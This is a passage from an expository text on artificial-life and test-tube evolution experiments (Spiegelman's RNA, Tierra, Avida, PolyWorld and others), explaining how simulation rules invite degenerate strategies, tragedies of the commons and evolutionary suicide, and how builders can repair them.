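Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria, and its genes are a single strand of RNA about 4,200 units, called nucleotides, long. By 1965 the biologist Sol Spiegelman had purified the enzyme that copies this strand, so he could make the RNA multiply in a test tube without bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969*, he let the RNA multiply, moved a little of the product to a fresh tube of enzyme and raw materials, and repeated this fifteen times. Almost none of the original RNA remained in the last tube. When he added the copies to bacteria without cell walls, they still produced viruses as effectively as natural RNA did.

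Two years later, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, asked how the RNA would change if it only had to multiply quickly. They timed the transfers to carry over the molecules that were finished earliest. By the 74th transfer the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length, which left several hundred nucleotides. It multiplied faster than the original and could no longer make viruses.

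Longer chains take longer to copy, so halving a molecule's length roughly doubles its copying rate. In a bacterium, the virus needs most of its chain, which holds the instructions for its coat and for part of the copying enzyme. In the tube, the experimenters supplied the enzyme and a coat was useless, so the RNA needed little more than the stretches the enzyme recognises. In a later experiment with different enzymes, the evolved molecules shrank to 48 or 54 nucleotides, about the minimum the enzymes could bind.

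Someone hoping to see the virus improve would call this result degenerate, but Spiegelman's group had selected for speed and welcomed it. They suggested that a short molecule that competes with the virus for its enzyme might serve as an antiviral drug. By changing the conditions in the tube, they later selected variants that tolerated chemicals that interfere with copying. Test-tube evolution has since grown as a field, as Defrancesco notes in *Evolution at Warp Speed*. To keep the rest of the genome, an experimenter would have to make copying depend on it, for instance by carrying over only RNA that had first produced viruses.

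### Sharing out processor time

In Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, the builder can strengthen, weaken or reverse this pressure by changing one number. The programs occupy a block of memory that holds about 60,000 instructions, and they need processor time to run. The ancestor is 80 instructions long. It finds the markers at its beginning and end and subtracts their addresses to get its length. It then requests that much memory, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and splits off the copy as an independent program. The first copy takes 839 steps of processor time and each later one takes 813. When memory is 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that make the most errors.

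Programs take turns running, each for a short slice of processor time. The builder can fix the length of the slice or make it proportional to the program's size raised to some power. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reports that the smallest self-copying program to evolve had 22 instructions and needed 142 steps for each copy after the first. With fixed slices, it makes 5.7 copies in the time the 80-instruction ancestor takes to make one. If slices are proportional to size, the ancestor gets 80/22 times as much processor time, and the small program makes only 1.6 copies for each of the ancestor's. If slices are proportional to the square of size, the ancestor copies itself 2.3 times as fast as the small program.

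The runs broadly followed this arithmetic. Genomes shrank when the rules favoured small programs, down to a limit of 22 instructions in one run and 27 or 30 in others. When the rules favoured large programs, genomes usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run they passed 23,000. Size also changed under proportional slices, which Ray calls size-neutral. Programs of 80-odd instructions dominated for 178 million to 1.44 billion steps, then programs of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them within a million or two steps.

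In Tierra, Ray had set each program's slice of processor time equal to the size of its memory block, and the program's own code determined how large a block to request. After 15 billion steps of one run, he found a program of 36 instructions that requested room for 72 and so received twice the processor time. Its copying loop was also more efficient than the ancestor's because it copied three instructions on each pass, a technique programmers call loop unrolling.

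The program counted down from its false size of 72 while copying only 36 instructions, and the extra counting raised the number of steps per instruction from 5 to 6. Its copying loop therefore needed 216 steps, or three slices of 72. With its true size, it would have needed 180 steps, or five slices of 36. The ancestor's loop needed ten slices.

This is specification gaming as defined earlier, since the slice rule was meant to allocate time by program size but ended up allocating it by the memory each program requested. Ray presents it as an intricate adaptation and does not correct it. A builder who objected could base the slice on the number of instructions a program actually copies into its offspring.

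### Using another program's code

Tierra's memory rules had a larger effect. A program can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run its neighbours' code. When a program looks for a marker it does not contain, the system searches the surrounding memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away.

Changing a single bit in the ancestor turns the marker for the start of the copying code into the marker for the end of the program. A program born with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces a daughter of that length, which has no copying code. The daughter cannot copy itself alone, but it can find and run the copying code of a nearby ancestor. Such parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps of a run. They do not harm their hosts directly, but they compete with them for memory, and they copy faster because they are shorter. When hosts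 become scarce, the parasites' searches fail, their errors accumulate and the reaper deletes them. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles.

Hosts then evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two 79-instruction hosts, it reproduced a little and then died out, but it persisted indefinitely with the original ancestor as host. A 51-instruction parasite then evolved that could live on the resistant hosts. Other hosts evolved to take over a parasite's processor when it ran their code and make it copy them instead, which drove the parasites extinct. Next, 61-instruction programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, by passing control from neighbour to neighbour, followed by 27-instruction cheaters that intercepted the control as it passed.

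Ray welcomed all this because he wanted diversity and complexity to increase as they did at the start of the Cambrian period, when most of the major groups of animals appeared. In one test, he turned mutation off and put hosts of twenty different sizes together. After 30 million steps, only the eight smallest remained. When he repeated the test with a parasite added, sixteen sizes remained, counting the parasite.

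A builder who wants self-sufficient programs would see the 45-instruction parasite as a degenerate strategy. The obvious fix is to stop programs from running one another's code. A milder fix is to shorten the search distance so that fewer parasites find a host. Either change would also remove some of the interactions that Ray was looking for.

### How often copying goes wrong

A world without copying errors stops evolving once the best of its original types has taken over, but frequent errors damage good genomes faster than selection can preserve them. Ray ran Tierra at eight mutation rates. At the two highest, where each individual mutated once every one or two generations, the population often died out. Genomes became efficient fastest at one mutation every four generations. The mixture of hosts and parasites was richest, and lasted longest, at one every eight or sixteen generations. The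 best rate therefore depends on whether the builder wants efficient programs or a rich ecology.

The mutation rate also affects which kind of genome wins. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) showed this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, using Avida, a later world of self-copying programs in the tradition of Tierra. From each of 40 ancestors they evolved two populations under the same conditions, except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the leading program from the low-rate population copied itself more than one and a half times as fast as the leading program from the high-rate population. They then made the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster program won at low rates and the slower one won once the rate was high enough.

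The slower programs won because mutations damaged them less. Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape where neighbouring points are genomes one mutation apart. The fast programs were on high, narrow peaks, where most mutations sharply reduce fitness, while the slower ones were on lower but flatter ground, which is why the effect is called "survival of the flattest".

A simplified calculation shows how the winner changes. Suppose a copy carries $U$ mutations on average, each mutation has a fixed chance $s$ of making the copy useless, and mutations strike independently. The share of copies that work is then $e^{-sU}$, and a program that makes $v$ copies per unit of time produces

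$$v\,e^{-sU}$$

working copies. Let the fast program have $v = 1.5$ and $s = 0.6$, and the slow one $v = 1$ and $s = 0.2$. With half a mutation per copy, the fast program produces 1.11 working copies and the slow one 0.90. With two mutations per copy, the figures are 0.45 and 0.67. The two are equal at about one mutation per copy.

Wilke and colleagues wanted to test a prediction from the theory of rapidly mutating populations, and the experiment confirmed it, so they had nothing to fix. But raising the mutation rate to speed up evolution can backfire, because beyond a certain point the population gets better at tolerating mutations and worse at whatever else the rules reward. The simple remedy is to lower the rate. A builder can also have the program screen mutants and delete the unwanted ones. Researchers tried this in Avida, with an awkward result that a later section describes.

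### Births that cost nothing

In a much-repeated story about PolyWorld, an artificial life simulation built at Apple, the creatures sat still and bred in order to eat their young, because giving birth took no energy. Yaeger gives a somewhat different account in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*.

PolyWorld is a flat plain on which food grows. Each creature has a neural network that receives a strip of coloured pixels showing what lies ahead. The creature can eat, mate, fight, move, turn, narrow or widen its view, and brighten its face. Two creatures produce an offspring when they overlap and both try to mate. The program uses a score to choose parents until the population can sustain itself. After that, which creatures become parents depends only on survival.

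At each time step a creature spends

$$s\left(\sum_i a_i k_i + n + f\right)$$

units of energy. Here $a_i$ is how vigorously it performs behaviour $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $k_i$ is that behaviour's price. The cost of its neurons and their connections is $n$, and $f$ is a fixed charge for being alive. The whole sum is multiplied by the creature's strength, $s$, so strong creatures pay more for everything. In return they do more damage in fights.

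Every creature has two stores of energy. Eating fills both and activity drains both, but an attack drains only the first, called health-energy. When health-energy reaches zero, the creature dies and its body becomes food containing whatever energy is left in the second store. A healthy creature killed in a fight can therefore be a large meal. Yaeger used two stores so that predators could survive on what they killed.

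In early versions, a newborn received its starting energy from the program, and its parents gave up none of their own. Yaeger reports that a type he called "indolent cannibals" was most common then. These creatures stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with, fought and killed one another, and ate the dead. He describes them as exploiting an essentially free source of energy. He fixed this by making both parents give up some of their own energy at each birth, with a gene setting the fraction. After that, the behaviour reappeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where creatures that steered badly tended to collect.

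Yaeger's sedentary colonies still evolved when he removed the food that a death normally leaves behind. This result counts against the idea that the creatures bred in order to eat their young, which Yaeger does not claim. He concluded that the colonies' main advantage was a constant supply of mates nearby.

Requiring energy for each birth probably made such a difference because births that require none can support a colony even if nobody eats the dead. A newborn arrives with a supply of energy, and if it finds a mate before that runs out, it produces another newborn with a fresh supply. Staying close to relatives shortens the search for a mate. Eating the dead would recover some of the energy but isn't essential.

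A builder can look for such loopholes by tracing energy through every closed loop in the rules. If the program creates 50 units of energy from nothing for each newborn, parents who kill and eat their young at once gain up to 50 units, minus the energy they use in mating and fighting. If the 50 units come from the parents instead, the same loop can only lose energy. Deaths can also create energy in PolyWorld, because the program can give every corpse a minimum food value, which may be higher than the energy a starved creature has left. Yaeger also plotted the food energy entering the world against the food energy leaving it. A balance that does not settle near zero is a sign that energy is appearing or vanishing somewhere.

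*Natural Selection, Adaptive Evolution and Diversity in Computational Ecosystems* (Pichler, 2009), the doctoral thesis on the world where drifters evolved, rules out the loophole by making every birth lose some energy. A newborn starts with half the energy its body can hold, but the parent gives up six-tenths of that capacity, plus an amount for the size of the neural network.

### Edges and the use of sight

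Even the edge of the world can affect what evolves. When PolyWorld's edges wrapped round and food was plentiful, one population evolved to run straight ahead at full speed, constantly trying to eat and mate. Its members bumped into enough food and partners to survive. Yaeger calls them "frenetic joggers" and considers their solution adequate but not particularly interesting.

When the world had solid walls, many creatures circled its edge. This let them search for mates along a line instead of across a plane, and they could eat the bodies of creatures that had circled before them. Adding barriers inside the world did not stop this behavior, because creatures gathered along those too. When Yaeger made the edges deadly, members of the first population to sustain itself kept turning rapidly, which kept them from falling off but still let them explore enough to find food and mates.

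Yaeger built PolyWorld to see whether complex behaviour would evolve, and he assumed that vision was so useful that creatures would evolve to use it. But the joggers, cannibals, edge runners and spinning creatures could have lived as they did without sight. The first, modest sign that creatures were using vision was that some sped up when they saw something. Later, after Yaeger changed how genes specify the neural network, some creatures evolved to seek out food and circle it, and others to follow one another. He never saw either behaviour with the older networks, but he revised the program continually, so other changes may have contributed.

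Todd, Wilson and colleagues (1994), in *The blind breeding the blind*, studied how well creatures can do without senses. Their world is a grid of 64 by 64 squares, some of which grow food. A creature has no memory and inherits seven fixed probabilities, one for each action: eat, split in two, sit still, or move forward, backward, left or right. At every step it picks an action at random according to those probabilities. A creature that splits gives half its energy to its offspring.

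In a typical run, at most 40 per cent of the squares could hold food at once, and a grazed square took four steps to recover. The run began with 500 random creatures. Those most inclined to split drove the population up to 1,645 within seven steps and then starved, leaving about 300 creatures. A better-adapted population grew from these and settled at around 1,600. By the end, its members spent 83 per cent of their time trying to eat and 14 per cent moving.

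The mix of moves suited how fast food grew back. A creature whose only move is to turn round and step forward returns to its starting square in two moves, and one that always turns right, or always left, returns in four. When food took 2 steps to recover, 32 per cent of creatures used only the two-move loop and 14 per cent used only a four-move loop. When it took 12 steps, the figures were 17 and 40 per cent. Todd and colleagues interpret the loops as a crude clock that brings a creature back about when its food has regrown.

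The creatures moved less when moving used more energy. They moved 74 per cent of the time when it used none, 27 per cent when it used a tenth of a unit, 14 per cent when it used half a unit, the same as any other action, and 8 per cent when it used one unit. More surprisingly, they also moved more when food was denser. Todd and colleagues suggest that a creature moving blindly soon finds another meal where food is dense, but may starve on the way where it is sparse.

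Todd and colleagues welcomed these results because they wanted a baseline against which to measure the value of senses and memory. Builders who hope perception will evolve can use the same baseline to see how well agents do without sensors. In PolyWorld and in Pichler's world, sensors and neurons use energy, so they spread only if they help agents gain more energy than they use. Where energy is easy to get, agents may already gain plenty by acting blindly.

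One fix is to make food scarce enough that blind searching fails. Another is to move the food, as Pichler did to stop agents from settling permanently beside a source, though the drifters coped without steering.

### Creatures that stop breeding

At step 20,000 of the same typical run, only 175 of the 1,609 creatures could still split. The rest had inherited a splitting probability of zero. They ate, moved a little and stored energy. The average creature held more than 7,800 units of energy, up from 20 at the start.

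Starvation was the only cause of death in this world, so a creature with a steady supply of food could live indefinitely without breeding. Selection was expected to remove such creatures, because a line that never breeds dies out when chance kills its members. Todd and colleagues call the non-breeders effectively immortal and warn that they can bring evolution to an end.

In a full world, the breeders' births and deaths balance, so their growth rate $b - d$ is zero. A non-breeder that always finds enough food has no births and no deaths, so its growth rate is also zero. Non-breeders build up because nothing removes them and every mutation that switches off splitting adds another. As they accumulate, they eat food that the breeders need, and the breeders' growth rate falls below zero.

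A small risk of death at every step changes the result. If accidents killed one creature in a thousand per step, a non-breeder would live for 1,000 steps on average, a twentieth of this run, and leave no offspring. A maximum age would have the same effect. Both changes also alter which breeding types win, so a builder who adds either one has to work out the competition among breeders again.

### Tying breeding to eating or survival

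The remaining choice is what triggers a birth. In many simulated worlds, an agent breeds automatically when its energy passes a threshold. Pichler suspected that this rule limits what can evolve, because it turns success at feeding directly into offspring and gives the agent no control over when it breeds. He wanted diversity, so he compared three rules in otherwise identical worlds, with 100 runs of each.

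Under the first rule, an agent bred once it had filled its own store and collected the extra energy needed for a birth. Under the second, it bred at regular intervals for as long as it lived, so a longer life meant more offspring. The interval depended on its body and network. Under the third, which was described at the start, an agent moved energy into a separate reserve and bred when the reserve was full. It could save energy for offspring and put itself at greater risk, or hold back and live longer.

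Pichler let each run continue until a line had reached 1,500 generations and then measured the agents' size, solidness, neurons, connections, sensors and effectors (the parts that drive movement and breeding). He sorted all 300 results into seven groups and calculated the diversity under each rule as an entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of runs that fell into group $i$. The entropy $H$ is zero if every run ends in the same group, and it rises as the runs spread more evenly across groups. The value $2^H$ is the number of equally common groups that would give the same entropy.

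| Rule for breeding | Entropy | Equivalent number of groups | Behaviour Pichler observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy passes a threshold | 1.070 | 2.1 | Mostly drifters, with no active foraging or obstacle avoidance |
| A fixed interval passes | 1.400 | 2.6 | Obstacle avoidance was frequent, but active foraging absent |
| The agent fills a reserve | 2.042 | 4.1 | Active foraging and obstacle avoidance both occurred regularly |

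The reserve also gave the most diversity when Pichler sorted the runs into other numbers of groups. The behaviour under the interval rule makes sense, because an agent gets no extra offspring from food beyond what it needs to stay alive, but it lives longer and so has more offspring if it avoids collisions.

Pichler then returned to the reserve rule and changed the surroundings. He tried five combinations of 50 or 100 food sources with 0, 50 or 100 obstacles, and ran each 30 times. Populations were larger where there was more food, but diversity hardly changed. Agents evolved to avoid obstacles even in the world that had none, probably because they had to avoid one another. Within this range, the breeding rule mattered far more than the surroundings, though more extreme surroundings might have had an effect.

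The experiment shows clearly that the breeding rule matters, but less clearly that coupling is the reason, because the rules also differ in how much energy an agent must gain before its first birth. Let $c$ be an agent's energy capacity and $N$ the part of the birth energy that depends on its network. A birth takes $0.6c + N$, and a newborn starts with $0.5c$. Under the threshold rule, the newborn must reach $c + 0.6c + N$ before it can breed, so it has to gain $1.1c + N$. With a reserve, it can put nearly all its starting energy toward the birth, so it needs to gain little more than $0.1c + N$, plus the energy it uses in the meantime.

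The threshold therefore raises the energy needed for a first birth by about one full store, which is larger for a large body than for a small one. That alone might favour small drifters. Setting the threshold at the energy a birth uses, plus a small safety margin, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

A builder who wanted small agents that need little energy and turn food into copies might prefer the coupled rule, because its threshold would produce them more reliably.

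### Settings and the strategies they invite

The strategies below are degenerate only if the builder wanted something else. Builders had already tried some of the repairs, such as making parents give up resources for each birth. The others follow from the arithmetic and still need to be tested.

| Setting | Choice that causes trouble | Strategy it invites | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to copy | Shorter genomes copy faster, and nothing else counts | Discarding everything not needed for copying | Make copying depend on the functions worth keeping |
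| Share of processor time | Time follows the memory a program requests | Requesting more memory than the genome fills | Base the share on instructions actually copied |
| Access to others' code | Any program can run its neighbours' code | Parasites without copying code of their own | Block access or shorten the search distance |
| Copying errors | A very high rate | Slow genomes that tolerate mutation, or extinction | Lower the rate |
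| Energy of newborns | The program supplies it free | Sedentary colonies sustained by constant births | Charge parents at least what the newborn receives |
| Edges of the world | Solid walls | Circling the rim to meet food and mates | Wrap the edges, and make food scarce enough that running blindly fails |
| Supply of food | Plentiful, or always in the same place | Blind wandering, or sitting beside a source | Thin the food out and move it |
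| Causes of death | Starvation only | Well-fed creatures that never breed | Add accidents or a maximum age |
| Trigger for breeding | Automatic when stored energy passes a high threshold | Small drifters in nearly every run | Let agents put energy aside for offspring |

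## Checking whether selection harms the population as a whole

A population can eat all of its food even when the builder has set sensible energy use for each action and closed every loophole for free energy. Selection depends on how individuals do relative to one another, so a type that takes more than its share can spread even while it reduces the number of agents the world can feed. A survival-only simulation also has no score for how the population as a whole is doing.

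### Ten agents and one pool of food

Suppose ten agents share a pool that holds up to 100 units of food. Every season the agents eat, and the remaining food then doubles, up to the limit. Restrained agents take 4 units each and greedy agents take 8.

Ten restrained agents eat 40 units, and the other 60 grow back to 100. If two of the ten are greedy, the group eats 48, and the remaining 52 still grow back to 100. With three greedy agents, the group eats 52. The remaining 48 grow back to only 96, and the next three seasons begin with 88, 72 and 40. In the fifth season there isn't enough food for all ten.

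Until then, a greedy agent eats twice as much as a restrained one, however many of each there are. If agents leave offspring in proportion to what they eat and the population stays at ten, one greedy agent becomes about two after one generation and about three after two. One of the three could save the pool by holding back, but all ten agents would share the benefit, while that agent would leave half as many offspring as before.

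If a pool starts the season with $F$ units and the agents together eat $T$, the pool keeps its level only when $2(F - T)$ is at least $F$, which means $F$ must be at least $2T$.

| Greedy agents | Food eaten per season | Food needed at the start of a season | Result from a full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | Refills every season |
| 1 | 44 | 88 | Refills every season |
| 2 | 48 | 96 | Refills every season |
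| 3 | 52 | 104, more than the pool can hold | Runs out in the fifth season |
| 10 | 80 | 160, more than the pool can hold | Runs out in the second season |

The third column shows a danger that a head count would not reveal. With two greedy agents, the pool looks as full as before, but if a dry spell removes five units, the pool starts the next season with 95 and runs out six seasons later. The margin was 20 units before greed began to spread.

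This is a small version of the tragedy of the commons. In Garrett Hardin's 1968 description, each herder gains by adding another animal to a shared pasture, until the pasture is ruined. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, distinguish a collapsing tragedy, in which the resource disappears, from a component tragedy, in which competition leaves everyone worse off but the group persists. Trees are an example of a component tragedy. A tall tree shades its neighbours, so selection favours height, but a forest of tall trees gets no more light than a low one and has less left over for seed because every tree has built a thick trunk. Rankin and colleagues expect component tragedies to be very common. A builder is therefore less likely to see a population die out than to see one that is smaller or hungrier than it could be.

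### When selection drives a population extinct

The extreme case is evolutionary suicide, which Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, define as a process in which a viable population adapts in such a way that it can no longer persist. It requires a sudden transition to extinction, and selection must still favour the harmful trait when the population reaches that transition.

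The transition to extinction has to be sudden because invasion fitness depends on whether a new type can grow among the current residents. If the population shrank smoothly to zero as the trait changed, the last residents would hardly affect their surroundings. A type just past the extinction threshold could not sustain itself even in that almost empty environment, so it could not invade. When the transition is sudden, the residents are still numerous near the threshold, and a newcomer can do well at their expense even though a population made up only of its own type would collapse. As Gyllenberg puts it in a non-technical account, the population goes extinct from a relatively high density.

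Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013), in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, give a model that a builder of simulated worlds will recognise. Consumers eat a food species that has to be common enough to breed. With their settings, the food settles at a density of 1 when nobody eats it, and dies out by itself if it falls below 0.125. A rare consumer that harvests with intensity $s$ has the growth rate

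$$r = e s N - m - \mu C$$

where $N$ is the density of food, $C$ the density of consumers, $e$ the efficiency with which they turn food into offspring, and $m$ their ordinary death rate. The last term is extra deaths from direct competition, such as fighting. Since $r$ rises with $s$ at any density of food, selection always favours harvesting harder.

In the version with strong competition ($\mu = 6$), food and consumers both decline smoothly as harvesting intensifies. At an intensity of 4.28, the food density is still about 0.29, more than twice the level at which food would die out on its own. Harvesting slightly more intensely wipes out both species. The mathematics is similar to the pool's. A stable food level and a danger level move towards each other until they meet, and after that no safe level exists.

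Without direct competition ($\mu = 0$), the consumers die out at an intensity of 0.224, about a nineteenth of the figure with competition. Deaths from fighting keep consumer numbers down, which protects the food. A builder who removes fighting to make a world gentler may therefore cause the population to collapse at a lower intensity.

In this second version, selection maximises harvesting intensity. Such worlds pass the invasion tests described earlier, and the winner is the type that can live on the least food. That type can be so efficient that consumer and food numbers begin to swing up and down, and the swings grow until one takes the food below the level from which it can recover.

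Selection for faster breeding can be enough by itself to drive a population extinct. In Parvinen and Dieckmann's other example, a population of density $x$ becomes $s x^2 e^{-x}$ in the next time step, and selection always favours a higher growth rate $s$. As $s$ rises, the population reaches higher peaks and then crashes to lower densities. At a growth rate of about 19.63, the highest peak is 10.6, and the next step takes the population down to 0.054, which is just the density it needs to recover. Any faster growth leads to extinction.

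The warning signs therefore depend on whether the population fluctuates. If it is heading for collapse without fluctuating, food and population decline gradually first. If cycles or chaos will end the run, Parvinen and Dieckmann say that a gradual decline is not a reliable warning, and the sign to look for is a change in the size or timing of the fluctuations.

It is unclear how often this happens outside models. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that it appears in a variety of ecological models but has received little attention from empirical researchers. Rankin and colleagues describe one experiment with the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, whose cells cooperate to build a structure that releases spores. Cheats that don't help build the non-spore parts produce more spores than the others, so they invade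 and can destroy both the cooperation and the population. The review also points out that a collapse tends to destroy what a researcher would have studied.

When a simulated population dies out, its builder can use saved copies of the agents to check whether selection was the cause. Extinction alone does not prove that it was. Predators died out in runs by Kanagawa and Doya, which the next section discusses, and a small population can also die out by bad luck. The builder can take agents saved early in the run and agents saved shortly before the collapse, and run each group separately in the same world with copying errors switched off. The two groups should then compete in one world. If the late agents win the contest but die out alone, and the early agents survive alone, selection caused the extinction. The comparison can also reveal milder harm, such as when the late agents win but settle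 at a smaller number or leave less food in the world.

### Selecting whole groups

Experimenters have made selection favour the population in animals by breeding from whole groups. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, kept many separate populations of flour beetles and selected among them every 37 days, for large populations in one set and small ones in another. He used further populations to see what individual selection did on its own. According to Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, after nine rounds the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

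Cannibalism also became more common where Wade had bred from small populations and less common where he had bred from large ones. A beetle benefits from eating others, so selection within a population favours cannibals, but cannibalism keeps the population small. Selecting for large populations reduced cannibalism despite its advantage to individuals, while selecting for small populations acted in the same direction as selection within them. A builder who starts new runs from old runs that stayed small, because they are quick to compute, could accidentally select for cannibalism.

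In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) applied the method to laying hens, which peck one another to death when crowded. He housed hens with the same father together in one cage and kept or rejected each cage as a whole. Between the second and sixth generations, the annual death rate fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

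Muir's unselected comparison line had a death rate of 9.1 per cent, but those hens were kept in individual cages. So the selected hens, living in groups, died at about the same rate as ordinary hens living alone. Poultry World's *breeding gentler layers maintain production* reports a later test that kept the lines in similar conditions. In communal cages, 20 per cent of the group-selected hens died, against 54 per cent of a control line and 89 per cent of a commercial line.

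The commercial figure is the most relevant to a simulation that rewards individual success. Breeders had spent decades choosing the most productive individual birds, traditionally from hens in separate cages, where a bird's effect on its neighbours could not be seen. In Poultry World's *breeding to prevent cannibalism in hens*, Muir says that this unintentionally produced birds with a strong urge to dominate. In Purdue Alumnus's more dramatic account of his experiment, six of nine hens bred from the best individual layers soon died, but the comparison he reported in 1996 was with unselected birds.

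Wade and Muir both ranked groups and chose which would breed, so neither experiment selected for survival alone. The experiments show that cannibalism and pecking can decline when a lineage's success depends on the group it lives in. In a simulation with no fitness score, the rules have to create that dependence. For instance, local populations that ruin their food supply might die out and be replaced by the descendants of neighbours that used theirs more sparingly.

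Movement between groups easily weakens the effect. Goldsby and colleagues tested this with 400 separate groups in Avida, the world of self-copying programs. Each program could perform one of five tasks, some of which raised its copying speed more than others. Selection between individuals therefore favoured the task that raised copying speed most, while the experimenters repeatedly drew five groups at random and copied the one whose members covered the most tasks. Groups evolved to perform 4.51 of the five tasks on average, compared with 0.77 under individual selection alone. When 5 per cent of newborns landed in a different group from their parent, the average dropped to 2.99, and at 20 per cent it was 2.05. Holding the contests a fifth as often had a much smaller effect, with an average of 3.85. Restraint over food may not be equally sensitive to these changes as the division of work tested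 here, but it involves the same kind of conflict between individual and group.

### What lets restraint evolve unaided

Kinship can make selection favour restraint without the experimenter stepping in. Suppose there are many pools like the one described above, each with ten close relatives who are either all restrained or all greedy. Greedy relatives get 8 units each in the first season and share the last 40 in the second, which makes 12 each, and then they starve. Restrained relatives get 4 units each every season, so their total matches that of the greedy relatives in the third season and exceeds it from the fourth. Greed now lowers the long-run number of greedy agents, because the agents it harms have inherited the same behaviour.

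This advantage disappears if greedy agents can leave in time. A greedy agent that moves into a pool of restrained agents after its own pool runs out will again eat twice as much as its neighbours. Restrained agents also need somewhere to send their offspring. If a full pool can hold only ten agents, restraint produces no extra descendants until a greedy pool empties and newcomers can refill it. Rankin and colleagues state more generally that kinship favours restraint when individuals interact locally with close relatives but compete for resources with the whole population. A simulation that places every newborn beside its parent meets the first half of this condition, but may fail the second if relatives then compete mainly with one another.

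*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* describes soil microbes that release an enzyme, which breaks down matter into food that all of them can eat. In a large population at a single isolated site, with no empty neighbouring sites to fill, a mutant that makes less enzyme always grows faster because it uses less energy and eats the same food. Selection therefore lowers enzyme production until the microbes die out. In small populations, microbes that make more enzyme sometimes take over by chance.

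Other limits on greed do not require agents to be related. The simplest is to make greed use more energy than it gains. If collecting the extra 4 units in the pool example used more than 4 units of energy, greedy agents would have less left for breeding than restrained ones. Rankin and colleagues also point to diminishing returns, since an animal with a huge territory cannot travel fast enough to harvest all of it. They describe a feedback too, in which conflict reduces the population and so gives the survivors less reason to fight. Policing works in some insect colonies, where workers eat the eggs that other workers lay. It is harder to evolve when it takes a lot of energy, because an agent can save that energy by leaving the punishing to others.

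### Sustainable foraging in a world without rewards

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) looked for restraint in a survival-only simulation. The simulation runs for a million time steps without a reset, on a grid of 400 by 200 cells that holds up to 1,000 agents. Each agent sees the 15 by 15 square around it, and a small neural network with a memory controls its movement. The agent inherits the network's settings from its parent with random changes, and no reward guides it.

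Food grows mainly beside existing food, so agents that eat everything in a patch also prevent most of its regrowth. Food grows faster towards one side of the map, and a little appears at random anywhere. Agents start with 3 units of energy, the most they can hold. They lose 0.025 units at each step and gain 1 by eating. An agent that keeps its energy above a threshold for 140 steps produces an offspring in its own cell. An agent dies if it stays without energy for 200 steps or becomes older than 650 steps.

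The program collapsed in three of five runs, which Hamon and colleagues attribute to the exponential growth of both food and population. They had tuned the settings to find a stable world, so someone building a simulation with untuned settings might see more failures.

In the surviving run studied most closely, food was plentiful at first, and agents that moved a lot did well. The growing population then ate all the food across most of the map. After about 200,000 steps, agents that stayed near a patch of food and waited for it to spread became more common. They coexisted with travellers that moved mostly in straight lines and ate whatever they came across.

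To test whether staying put meant restraint, Hamon and colleagues took 50 agents from the end of the run and tested each one alone. They divided time into windows of 20 steps and measured the share of windows with food in view in which the agent ate. Nine of the 50 agents, which they call sustainable foragers, had a lower share when food was dense than when it was sparse. When the tests allowed breeding and newcomers appeared, consumption per agent rose. The group then slowed down again, and its members spread out and stayed near food without eating it.

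In the other surviving run, the agents removed nearly all the patches. Most of the agents were travellers living on food that grew at random, and sustainable foraging was only occasional. This random growth probably kept the population alive, since on a bare map it adds 4 units per step, enough to hold the energy of 160 agents steady if they found all of it. The food in the model of evolutionary suicide has no such reserve.

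Restraint evolved without a score, but it was clear in only one run of five, and only in a minority of the agents tested from that run. Even that run went through what Hamon and colleagues call a near tragedy of the commons, when food survived in a few patches while most of the map stayed depleted. They conclude that agents selected by a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition for breeding, learn sustainable behaviour. The result supports the weaker claim that such behaviour can appear and persist for a long time under these rules.

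Why it appeared is also unclear. Hamon and colleagues suggest that kinship may be responsible, because newborns start where their parents are and inherit whatever food the parents left, but they had not tested this. Another possible explanation is the breeding rule. One meal every 40 steps keeps an agent's energy steady, and an agent that stays above the threshold breeds every 140 steps however much more it eats. Eating more therefore brings few extra offspring, unlike in the pool example, where every additional unit helps.

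Two changes to the program would help separate these explanations. The first is to place newborns in random cells, so that a parent's restraint no longer protects its offspring's food supply. The second is to let agents store unlimited energy and breed each time they have saved a fixed amount, so that every meal counts towards reproduction. If restraint disappeared only after the first change, kinship would be the more likely cause. If it disappeared only after the second, the agents had been restrained because eating more gained them nothing.

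## Finding out what the evolved agents pursue

Hamon and colleagues had to infer restraint from how their foragers ate, because nothing inside those agents marked one outcome as better than another. In other simulations, each agent inherits a reward function, a rule that turns what the agent senses and does into a single number. The agent learns to increase that number by repeating whatever raised it, a process called reinforcement learning. Births and deaths alone decide which reward functions persist, so researchers can inspect the surviving ones late in a run to see what the agents have come to pursue.

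Most turn out to reward eating. Some also reward moving for its own sake, eating poison or approaching predators.

### An inherited sense of good and bad

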